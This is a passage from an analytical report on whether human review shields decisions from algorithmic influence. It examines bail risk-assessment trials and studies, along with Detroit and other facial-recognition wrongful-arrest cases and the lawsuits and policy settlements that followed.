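| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
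| Signature bond where the PSA recommended it | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |
| Decisions matching the PSA | 69.9% (659 of 943) | 75.5% (716 of 948) |

As in Virginia, shifts in opposite directions cancelled out in the total, because the PSA made cash bail more common for some people and less common for others. Showing commissioners the PSA raised agreement with its recommendations by a net 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the agreement was not caused by the printout, since commissioners matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it. If nobody moved away from the PSA, showing it reversed nearly one in five of the decisions in the other 30%, where commissioners would have disagreed with it.

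The commissioners' error rate was about the same with and without the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if it required cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime. On the whole, the commissioners' overrides improved on the PSA's recommendations in this county, mainly because the PSA recommended cash bail for too many people who did not need it. Following it automatically would have been worse than the commissioners' decisions with or without it.

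The trial ran until the end of 2019, and researchers then followed the cases for two years. The summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), describes modest but statistically significant changes toward the recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% without the PSA to 45% with it, and most of the difference went to cash bail of $500 or less.

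The PSA made no measurable difference to what happened after the hearing. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly. Danser and colleagues suspect that the PSA sorted people poorly by risk. They also estimate that the type of bail affected the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people. Someone who sues over a recommendation must therefore prove more than that it changed the decision. For example, the PSA may have led a commissioner to demand $300 from a person who paid it and went home the same day.

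The trial probably understates the PSA's influence if commissioners learned from the even-numbered cases how it tends to score defendants and applied that knowledge to the odd-numbered ones. The prosecutor and the defense lawyer also saw the PSA and could argue from it, so the measured effect includes any influence it had through their arguments as well as directly on the commissioner.

Occasionally an official explains at the hearing what role a recommendation played. At one Dane County hearing that PBS Wisconsin reported on, the prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond from a man with three pending misdemeanor cases and a missed court date. Asmus, who was deciding the matter, called it "a close call", ordered a signature bond and chose to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Such a remark is better evidence about a particular decision than an average effect measured in a trial.

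### Advice without new information in Kentucky

Most risk tools deliver a prediction together with advice about how to act on it, so researchers cannot easily tell which of the two changed a decision. Kentucky introduced them separately. From March 2011 it used the same checklist throughout to rate arrested people as low, moderate or high risk. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and could mention the rating, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. In June 2011 a new law advised judges not to set money bail for anyone rated low or moderate risk, but gave no such advice about high-risk cases. A judge who disagreed only had to state a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

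In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges set bail without money in 32% of cases, although 90% fell into the categories that the law would soon cover. After judges began receiving the recommendations, the rate of bail without money rose by 15 percentage points in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk ones, an increase of about half from a base of 31%.

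The law also required judges to consider the rating, which had been optional, so some of the increase may have come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright therefore compared cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, which falls between 13 and 14 points on the checklist. Judges heard the category but not the score. After the law, cases just under the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get bail without money than cases just over it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, because judges responded to the label and because people just over the line more often had felony convictions. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the advice.

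Albright then corrected for judges who had not been using the ratings. To estimate how often judges had used them, Albright compared people on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, who received the same advice. The gap at that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. With this correction, the effect of the advice alone is between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

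A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Bail without money also rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%, for people with no criminal history who were arrested for a misdemeanor. Judges did not need a rating to see that these people were low risk.

Albright's main weakness is that it covers less than three months before the law, so its estimate of the earlier gap at the moderate-high line is imprecise. Bail without money is also not the same as release, since some people given money bail pay it and go home. According to Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an earlier study found that Kentucky's tool did not increase releases overall, because judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

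### Cover for the official

If judges had used the advice only as information, it should have changed nothing, because they could already hear the rating. Albright's explanation is that the advice made a mistake less damaging to the judge personally. The public can see the error when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether a person kept in jail would have behaved well.

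In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when *p* × *M* is greater than *q* × *D*. Here *p* is the chance that the person will miss court or commit a crime if released without paying, *M* is the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens, *q* is the chance that requiring bail will keep the person in jail, and *D* is what the judge loses by jailing someone. In an invented example where *p* is 0.2, *M* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *D* is 3, the judge compares 2 with 1.5 and requires bail. If the state advises release, and *M* drops to 7 because the judge can share the blame for a bad outcome, the judge compares 1.4 with 1.5 and does not require bail, even though the defendant's risk is the same.

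The same reasoning makes departing from a harsh recommendation riskier for a judge. Albright cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to commit a lethal crime. People were angry partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. That might explain why sentences for sex offenders fell overall after Virginia adopted a tool that could only recommend longer ones, since a low score gave judges some political protection for leniency. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a 2022 paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, models a related effect, where people treat the recommendation as a default and are averse to departing from it.

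This is a problem for the human sign-off defense. An official who follows a bad recommendation can blame the algorithm, while the people who built or bought the algorithm blame the official. If both excuses are accepted, nobody is held responsible for the decision. Albright gives an example of the second excuse from health care. After researchers found racial bias in a tool that helped select patients for extra care, the company behind it replied that its output was "just one of many data elements". That reply works best if doctors judge each patient independently. But a tool that doctors can blame for mistakes gives them a reason not to, and the reason grows stronger the more others accept that following the tool was reasonable.

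The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that the advice changed decisions, because Albright observed judges' bail decisions but not their fears. Kentucky's advice came from the legislature, and some judges may have followed it out of respect for the law or to avoid giving even a brief reason. The advice influenced their decisions whatever the motive. Evidence from U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement is similar but less conclusive. Release rates there fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, as Albright notes, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from removing the recommendations.

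### What a 30–40% increase means for a single case

Albright's headline figure is that the advice increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cutoff. This is a relative increase, calculated by dividing rises of 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points by a base rate of 16%, which gives 29% and 39% before rounding.

Without the advice, judges would have set bail without money in 160 of every 1,000 such cases. With it, they did so in 206 to 222. If no case moved the other way, the advice accounts for 46 to 62 of those 206 to 222 decisions, or 22% to 28%. In general, if a recommendation raises the rate of a decision by a fraction *r*, the share of those decisions that depended on it is *r* / (1 + *r*). The rounded increases of 30% and 40% give shares of 23% and 29%.

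Misreading the figure as percentage points would change the conclusion. A rise of 30 to 40 points from a base of 16% would mean that 65% to 71% of the lenient decisions depended on the advice.

On the correct reading, the tool changed many decisions, but any particular decision was probably not one of them. Suppose one of the 222 people released on lenient bail injures somebody, and the victim sues. With no other evidence about the case, the chance that the judge would have required money without the advice is at most 28%. A civil court that asks whether the advice more likely than not made the difference would have to answer no for any of the 222, although that answer would be wrong for 62 of them. If cases arrived at a steady rate, Kentucky judges had the advice in roughly 100,000 cases by June 2013, so even an effect of 5 percentage points would mean about 5,000 changed decisions.

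The same arithmetic applies when the decision hurts the defendant. In Danser and colleagues' example from Dane County, the PSA raised the share of people required to post cash bail from 42% to 55% among those who scored 5. About 24% of those required to post cash would have received a signature bond if the commissioner had not seen the PSA.

The assumption that no case moved the other way is not exactly true, but the error would have to be large to matter here. To account for more than half of the 222 lenient decisions, the advice would have had to produce at least 112 of them. Since the net gain was 62, it would also have had to turn at least 50 lenient decisions into demands for money, nearly a third of the original 160. Advice to be lenient is unlikely to have had that effect.

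More than half of the decisions can be attributed to the recommendation only if it more than doubles the rate at which judges make them. Evidence about a particular case can also raise the probability that the recommendation caused the decision, as the official's remark about a close call does in the Dane County hearing. A defender can use such evidence too, for example by showing that the judge always released first-time offenders charged with minor crimes.

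### Judges who override

Bail judges in one large mid-Atlantic city often override their risk tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) examines 37,855 cases there, decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool recommended release, with or without conditions, or detention. Judges departed from 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% of recommendations overall. This count is conservative because it includes only overrides that changed whether the person was released. Judges also set money bail, which the tool never recommended, in about 47% of cases.

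The recommendations still had an effect. At the score where the tool switched from recommending release to recommending detention, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points. Whether the recommendation was the probable reason for a particular detention depends on how many people just below the cutoff stayed in jail anyway. Among everyone with a release recommendation, 12% stayed in jail. If the figure just below the cutoff were also 12%, it would rise to about 26% just above it, and about 54% of detentions there would have depended on the recommendation. The true share is probably lower, because people near the cutoff are riskier than the average person with a release recommendation. But the example shows that the Kentucky result is not a general rule. If a decision is rare without the tool, a moderate increase caused by the tool can account for most of the cases in which that decision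 is made.

Angelova and colleagues mainly asked whether judges' overrides improved on the algorithm's recommendations. For each judge, they compared how often released defendants missed court or were arrested again with how often this would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of people. Since nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done, they estimated it from differences between strict and lenient judges, who received their cases roughly at random. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. 69% did worse than a rule that released people at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues reported the same division between judges in the version published in *The Review of Economic Studies*.

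The successful judges seem to have used relevant information that the tool lacked, such as what they learned at the hearing. They paid little attention to irrelevant events. The less successful judges became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated defendant accused of a serious violent crime while on release. The successful judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but had similar politics and experience to the others.

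These findings support the sign-off defense in part, because the judges could refuse the recommendations and a few of them added something valuable. But both groups of judges overrode at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, which weakens the defense when an organization cites its override rate as proof of careful review. That rate would be much the same if the review made decisions worse.

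The estimates are imprecise, especially the 69%, which has a standard error of 14 points. They also assume that judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, as the law there requires. And since every judge saw the tool's output, comparing judges cannot measure the tool's total influence. The result conflicts with the one from Dane County, where the commissioners did better than the PSA. Whether humans or tools are more accurate probably depends on the particular human and tool. Child welfare screeners in Pennsylvania have also corrected for some of a tool's errors.

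### A tool that judges ignored

*Ghosting the Machine* draws on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, which introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020, ten years after its legislature ordered one. Pruss found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticized this tool, so general distrust of algorithms does not explain the reaction.

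Pruss blames the way the courts and the state's sentencing commission had organized things. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the tool's most controversial features one by one. The final version did not show judges the risk score or even the risk category. It displayed "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk, as a suggestion that the judge order a background report, and "NA" for everyone else. Counties already had their own habits about when to order such reports, and judges had received poor information about the tool. The commission's early analysis also found no effect on sentences.

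Of these studies, this one best supports the human sign-off defense. If a Pennsylvania judge imposed a terrible sentence in that period, the tool probably didn't influence it. The evidence rests partly on what judges said about themselves, and only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. But those 15 were probably more familiar with risk tools than most judges, so judges in general may have used this tool even less.

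The finding does not extend far beyond Pennsylvania. A box that suggests ordering a report gives a busy judge more work and no protection from blame if the sentence turns out to be wrong. Kentucky's advice did protect judges from blame, and following it took no effort. A firm that cites judges ignoring a tool should first show that its own product resembles that tool.

### Where the evidence stands

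Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in courts and concluded that the tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. They found no sign that judges rely on the tools too heavily, and they cite declining use of the tools in Virginia as evidence against growing automation bias. In one laboratory experiment they describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. An analysis of 22 observational studies, which they also discuss, found small reductions in incarceration where courts used risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

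The average effects in Dane County can fairly be called "modest," but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review gives the defense less support than it seems to. They call the trial a null result because the PSA did not change the commissioners' error rates, but the interim data suggest that it changed who suffered the errors. The review also reports that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 figures, 70% is the agreement rate for commissioners who did not see the PSA, and the rate for those who did was 75.5%.

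The review uses the trial's interim data, so it omits the significant shifts in the final report, and it does not discuss Albright's Kentucky study. Even with those included, the evidence comes from a handful of American courts and mostly from simple checklists. The effect ranges from nothing detectable in Pennsylvania to an increase of about a third in lenient decisions near Kentucky's cutoff.

Frequent overrides do not rule out over-reliance. They show that judges reject some of a tool's recommendations, but they show little about how carefully judges examine the ones they accept. Albright's data contain no record of what the judge and the court officer discussed on the phone. A judge who rejects half of all detention recommendations may still approve the other half without questioning them.

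## Detroit police and the "investigative lead only" rule

Police run a face search when they have a picture of a suspect but no name, which is much earlier in a case than when a judge reads a risk score. In Detroit, these searches produced the wrong name at least three times, and police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, Robert Williams in January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 for crimes they had not committed. Since September 2019, the department's policy has been that a match is only an investigative lead, not grounds for an arrest. Several people approved the steps between each match and the arrest, so the Detroit cases are a good test of whether a series of human checks keeps the arrests from being attributed to the software.

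### From a picture to an arrest

The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supports Woodruff's lawsuit, explains how a facial recognition search works. Police start with a probe image, such as a still from a security video. Software converts the face into a faceprint, a coded map of the distances between its features, and compares it with the faceprints in a database. It gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the most similar photos, which can number from 10 to 500 in Detroit. An analyst looks through them and may choose one as the lead. A detective then investigates that person, often by showing a witness a photo lineup. If the witness picks that person, the detective requests an arrest warrant. In Woodruff's case, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant.

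The software measures resemblance, and some photo in the database will always resemble the probe image most. Michigan's mugshot database already held more than five million photos several years ago. Suppose that one photo in 100,000 looks enough like a suspect to make the list. The search then returns about 50 strangers. If Michigan police have never arrested the suspect, all 50 candidates are wrong. If they have, the suspect is a 51st candidate and could be anywhere on the list. The analyst sees much the same list either way. A bigger database is more likely to include the suspect, but it also includes more lookalikes.

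James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if officers used it by itself. His rough estimate implies that the department was counting on its staff to catch nearly all the errors. Analysts do reject some lists. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, only 60% of the 115 search requests in 2020 produced a possible match.

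### The rule in Detroit and New York

The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019) allowed searches only for violent crimes and first-degree home invasions. Every report of a lead had to state that the department provided the result "only as an investigative lead" and that it "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION OF ANY SUBJECT". Officers had to establish any connection to the crime through "further investigation". The policy called for a thorough and comprehensive investigation but did not specify what it had to include, and did not mention lineups.

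The policy also required a second examiner and a supervisor to "corroborate" each lead in writing. Their review can catch a careless choice, but they look at the same probe image and candidate as the first examiner, so their agreement is not independent corroboration.

New York's current rule is similar. Under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), revised that February, a possible match is "an investigative lead only" and cannot by itself justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. A trained investigator compares the faces, colleagues review the choice and a supervisor approves it. The policy is more explicit than Detroit's first because it requires "other corroborating evidence" before an arrest, but its rules of use do not mention lineups or require the corroboration to be independent of the match.

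In its policy, the NYPD also claims that it has never arrested anyone "solely" because of a face search. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, list Trevis Williams among the people wrongly arrested after a false match. New York police arrested him in April 2025, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Both statements can be true, because an arrest based on a match and one further step is not based solely on the match, even if the match led to that step.

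### Michael Oliver and Robert Williams

In May 2019 a man snatched a phone. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, a detective took a distorted still from cellphone footage that did not show the man's face clearly. A search returned Michael Oliver as a possible match, and a witness then picked him from six photos. Police jailed Oliver for more than two days. Yu and Wessler cite the tattoos covering both his arms as a visible difference from the man in the picture.

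When Oliver sued, the city's lawyers relied on the human steps in the case. They argued in a motion that an eyewitness identification is enough for probable cause, the reasonable grounds police need for an arrest, and that a state court had already ruled against Oliver on that point. They withdrew the motion in March 2024, and Oliver settled for $110,000 that year.

Robert Williams's case began with a 2018 theft from a Shinola store in Detroit. Facial recognition software falsely matched the thief to Williams's driver's license photo, Ed White (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. Police then showed six photos to a Shinola employee, who picked Williams. But the employee had not been at the store during the theft and knew the thief only from the surveillance video. The employee was therefore comparing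 a photo of Williams with pictures of the thief, as the software and the analyst had already done.

Slides in the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) state that the department had no formal policy when the detective requested the search, that a comprehensive policy would have prevented the arrest, and that the investigation fell below department standards. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department told a local radio station that it had since created a policy with "three independent sign offs".

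The lack of a policy explains the search better than it explains Williams's arrest. Detroit's policy, with its "investigative lead only" warning, took effect on September 19, 2019, almost four months before police arrested him. The department has a stronger argument about the type of crime, because the policy did not allow face searches for shoplifting. But it did allow them for carjacking, the crime in Woodruff's case.

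### Porcha Woodruff

In January 2023 a man told Detroit police that an armed robber had taken his car, and that a woman he had just given a ride to was involved. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the investigating officer found gas station video of a woman returning the victim's stolen phone and sent stills to the department's analysts. The woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The search produced 73 candidates, which an analyst narrowed to Woodruff, but the judge found no evidence of how he did it.

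| Date in 2023 | Human step | Connection to the match |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | An analyst chooses Woodruff; a second analyst and a manager approve | They review the result of the search |
| February 3 | A detective assembles a lineup and the victim picks Woodruff | Woodruff is in the lineup because of the match |
| February 4 | The officer reads Woodruff's criminal history and requests a warrant | The request relies on the victim's choice |
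| By February 16 | A captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approve | They approve the officer's request |

Nine people took part in these steps, but none of them contributed evidence against Woodruff that was independent of the match. The independent evidence pointed away from her. The victim said the woman called herself Trinidad. Police also caught a man driving the stolen car, who looked at a picture of the woman, called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. A different name does not rule someone out, but a Facebook friend is easy to look for. Woodruff's criminal history also listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, which the officer had not seen on the woman in the video.

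The officer realized the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. By then the approvals were hard to undo. The officer testified that she could not disregard a valid warrant, and a magistrate told her that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss it. Woodruff was released that evening and went to the hospital with contractions. The prosecutor dropped the case on March 7.

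Two days after the arrest, the officer requested a warrant for Woodruff's phone records, stating that there was probable cause to think they would help the case. A prosecutor approved the request and a judge signed it, though it did not mention the pregnancy or the tattoo. Police never carried out the search.

The algorithm's influence is much easier to establish here than in Loomis's sentencing. Judge Horne had Loomis's record in front of him regardless of the score, whereas only the search connected Woodruff to the carjacking. Without it, the police would have had no reason to put her photo in the lineup, so the match was a but-for cause of her arrest. According to the ACLU's brief, police also based their warrant requests for Oliver and Williams on a false match followed by a witness's identification.

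### Who answered for the arrest

Detroit's next police chief, James White, said the software had done what it was designed to do and blamed the detective and the lineup, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. He said the lineup broke department policy by including the photo that the software had matched, which he likened to using "a suspect's twin".

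The court record contradicts him about the photo. According to the ACLU's brief, the search returned a photo from 2019, but the lineup contained a mugshot from 2015. A ban on reusing the matched photo would therefore not have protected Woodruff, because any good photo of her would have shown the witness the same lookalike.

In court, the officer's defense relied on the people who acted after the match. Her lawyers cited the victim's identification and the magistrate's warrant, and argued that she had not personally made the arrest. Judge Judith Levy rejected the last argument because the officer had led the investigation and written the warrant request, but she ruled for the officer in August 2025. A warrant from a magistrate is generally a complete defense to a claim of false arrest unless the officer lied or was reckless about the truth. Levy thought leaving out the tattoo may have been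 negligent, but she found no evidence of recklessness. She also found that the officer had no legal duty to investigate further when she knew of nothing that cleared Woodruff.

Levy could not rule on whether the face match had tainted the lineup, because Woodruff's lawyer declined to adopt the ACLU's argument that it had. Levy added that the officer would probably have had immunity anyway, since police had no warning from earlier cases against relying on a match in this way. The city had left the lawsuit by agreement in November 2024. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling, and that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

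The ruling therefore concerns one officer's liability and does not weaken the evidence that the search led to the arrest. It also shows how each person involved can use the sign-off defense. The chief blamed the detective, the detective's lawyers relied on the witness and the magistrate, and the magistrate had relied on the detective's written request.

### How a match affects a lineup

A lineup can be a useful test if police suspect somebody for reasons unrelated to appearance, such as fingerprints or a stolen phone in a coat pocket. An innocent suspect is then unlikely to look much like the culprit, so a witness who picks that person adds evidence against them. A face search removes this protection because it selects people for looking like the culprit. The other photos in the lineup, called fillers, come from an ordinary collection and usually look less like the culprit.

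A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose one lead in ten is right, and a witness picks the real culprit from a lineup 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect of ordinary appearance 10% of the time, a pick raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 40%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, a pick raises it only to about 12%. In both cases, all the detective sees is a witness choosing the suspect's photo.

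Margaret Bull Kovera, an expert on eyewitness identification, made this point in a report for Robert Williams's lawsuit, which the ACLU's brief quotes. The software had selected Williams's photo from millions, while the fillers came from what a detective called "photos that we had saved, lots of photos of people". Kovera thought Williams very probably looked more like the thief than any filler did. She added that researchers have repeatedly found that dissimilar fillers lead witnesses to identify innocent suspects more often.

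The carjacking victim in Woodruff's case had spent hours with the woman, so he should have been a better witness than the Shinola employee, but he still chose Woodruff. The officer suspected that somebody had drugged him, so his memory may have been poor. The officer also knew which photo was the lead, and was in the room asking whether he was sure. The lookalike problem may therefore not fully explain his mistake, but these other weaknesses do not make his choice a better check on the software.

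*Staub* was an employment case, but its requirement that a superseding cause have an independent origin is useful here. A witness's choice of a face that the software put in the lineup has no independent origin, even though the witness is a separate person trying to be honest.

### Reviewers who already know the answer

Analysts and officers who compare two photos already know that the software has rated the faces as similar. The ACLU's brief warns of automation bias at this stage and adds that reviewers may assume the right person is on the list.

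The brief also cites research by David White and colleagues, who told the UK Parliament in 2021 that people are wrong half the time, on average, when deciding which faces in a candidate list match the search image. This figure measures accuracy, but without a comparison group that had not seen the software's ranking, it does not show how much the ranking influenced people's decisions.

The figure still gives an idea of how well Detroit's three sign-offs catch mistakes. If three reviewers each erred half the time, independently, all three would be wrong in one case in eight. But the second examiner and the supervisor are reviewing a colleague's choice, and a hat or a blurred image would mislead all three in the same way. Their mistakes will tend to coincide, so the true rate is probably higher than one in eight.

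Police can also receive a face recognition match without being told how it was made. Yu and Wessler describe Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list, and a recipient ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. The detectives compared the photos, thought the two women looked alike, and did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland. A warning about face searches could not have helped much in those two counties, because police there were not told about the search.

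### The 2024 settlement

In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Robert Williams $300,000 and to change its rules. The terms are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the city did not admit liability. The new rules address the contamination problem directly:

- Police may not arrest someone, or request a warrant, on the basis of a face match and a lineup alone. They need "additional independent reliable evidence".
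- Before any photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence independent of the match connects the suspect to the crime.
- Only people who saw the culprit in person may view a lineup, which would have excluded the Shinola employee.
- The person running the lineup must not know who the suspect is, and must show the photos one at a time.
- Any warrant request must include a report on the search that describes flaws in the probe image and gives the date of the matched photo.

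Some of these changes had begun earlier. After Woodruff sued in 2023, Chief White announced that police would need evidence outside the technology that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The standard warning also changed, from "further investigation" in the 2019 version to "further independent investigation" in the settlement version.

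The warning now also states that a result "will always be false" if the suspect has no photo in the database. An officer who reads this knows that even a careful search can produce a name when the database contains no correct match.

The requirement for independent evidence before a lineup matters most. Showing photos one at a time makes it harder for a witness to choose whichever face looks closest, and an administrator who does not know the suspect cannot give hints, but a witness can still mistake a lookalike for the culprit. Filling the lineup with other lookalikes is not a good solution either, because even a witness who remembers the culprit well might fail to choose. Under the new rules, police should avoid fillers who resemble the suspect that closely, such as faces from a search.

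The form on which officers record their further evidence has boxes for a DNA match, a fingerprint hit and phone records, but also one for "Witness Statements". A witness who has seen the lead's photo may give a statement no more independent than the lineup was. Two commanding officers must approve the request, so the protection depends on whether they ask if the witness had already seen the photo.

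The settlement also required an audit of every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a face search lead. Auditors had to record the independent evidence supporting each arrest or warrant, and the department had to tell prosecutors about any that had none. In 2026 the department told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

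Detroit police now rarely use facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The department attributes the decline to the stricter rules. These may have made leads less useful to detectives, who must find independent evidence before showing a lead to a witness. The lawsuits, bad publicity and extra approvals may also have discouraged searches.

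### Does the rule fail only when police ignore it?

Police departments argue that face searches solve crimes and that the "lead only" rule is sound if officers follow it. At its best, this argument is reasonable. If a search suggests a name, and DNA or phone records then show that the person was at the scene, it hardly matters that the software could have been wrong. The Michigan State Police say that without the technology, examiners would have to compare images by hand, which would be slower and put the public at greater risk.

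Detroit police told BridgeDetroit that they have no statistics on how often a search has led to an arrest or a conviction. The three known wrongful arrests are better compared with the number of arrests that followed a match than with the several hundred searches, because most searches may never lead to an arrest. The audit should have produced that arrest count for the years up to 2023.

Some wrongful arrests do fit the claim that officers ignored the rule. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) gives the example of Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man whom police jailed for nearly a week over a crime in Louisiana, where he had never been. Louisiana officers obtained the warrant based only on a face recognition match, although their agency had signed a contract acknowledging that officers must do further research to verify results.

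The claim fits Woodruff's case less well. The 2019 policy allowed searches for this type of crime, three staff members approved the lead, and the officer held a lineup before requesting a warrant. The police can fairly reply that one lineup is not the "thorough and comprehensive investigation" that the policy required. But a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate all let the case go ahead, so the officer was not alone in thinking the lineup was enough. If experienced officials can arrest the wrong person while believing they are following the rule, it needs better wording as well as better compliance.

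Yu and Wessler's 2026 tally suggests that this problem is common. They count 14 people in the United States whom police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after a false match, and attribute at least seven of those arrests to tainted lineups, an extra step that made the mistake more convincing. In a letter about Maryland's policy, the ACLU of Maryland says police had received the "lead only" warning in most of the known cases. The ACLU campaigns for bans on police use of the technology, but its list names the people and police forces involved, so others can check it.

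The tally is probably too low. In an October 2024 investigation cited in the ACLU's brief, The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used face searches, from departments in 15 states. It found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. People who do not know that a face search led to their arrest cannot report it. Phil Mayor, one of Robert Williams's lawyers, told ABC News that people charged after a match and a lineup often face significant pressure to plead guilty, and a guilty plea makes a wrongful arrest harder to discover.

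The ACLU's list includes no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's. The new rules may be the reason, but the department obtained only one lead in 2025, so it had little opportunity to repeat the mistake.

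## Wrongful-arrest suits in 2026: Osorio v. Kilmer and Lipps v. Fargo

Porcha Woodruff lost her case against a Detroit officer largely because a magistrate had signed the warrant. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that a warrant was not enough to end a similar case, *Osorio v. Kilmer*, at an early stage. The plaintiff says the detective's only evidence was a face match and that the detective did not tell the court this. Suits over arrests in Tennessee and Florida raise the same issue, but more people and agencies were involved between the match and the jailing.

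### A fake check in Florence

On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using what looked like a forged Texas driver's license. The teller refused and the man left. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (in the newsletter Uniting Now, 2026) reports that Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. The search returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. Kilmer decided the suspect was Osorio. The lawsuit does not explain why he chose that result, but it alleges that Osorio looked very different from the man at the bank and that Kilmer did nothing more to confirm the match.

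Kilmer applied for an arrest warrant. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on January 9, 2025, and sent him to Kentucky, where he faced felony forgery charges. He spent more than two weeks in jail before he was released on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges that May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man was at the bank. In January 2026 he sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

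If this account is right, Kilmer could have seen from the search result that at least one match was wrong, because the software returned two people and the man at the bank could be only one of them. Unless Kilmer had a reason to prefer Osorio, the chance that Osorio was the man at the bank was at most one in two, and lower given that both matches could have been wrong.

However, probable cause does not require better than even odds. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court let police arrest all three men in a car that contained cocaine, although none of them admitted owning it. But those men were with the drugs, whereas only a resemblance connected Osorio to the bank.

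The match's influence is as clear here as in Woodruff's case. On the facts alleged, without the match, a detective in Kentucky would have had no reason to think of a man in Nebraska. The dispute is about who is answerable for the arrest.

### The judge who signs the warrant

The Fourth Amendment requires searches and seizures to be reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that this ordinarily means police need a warrant supported by probable cause. A warrant matters to the human sign-off defense because it adds a second human decision, made by someone who does not work for the police.

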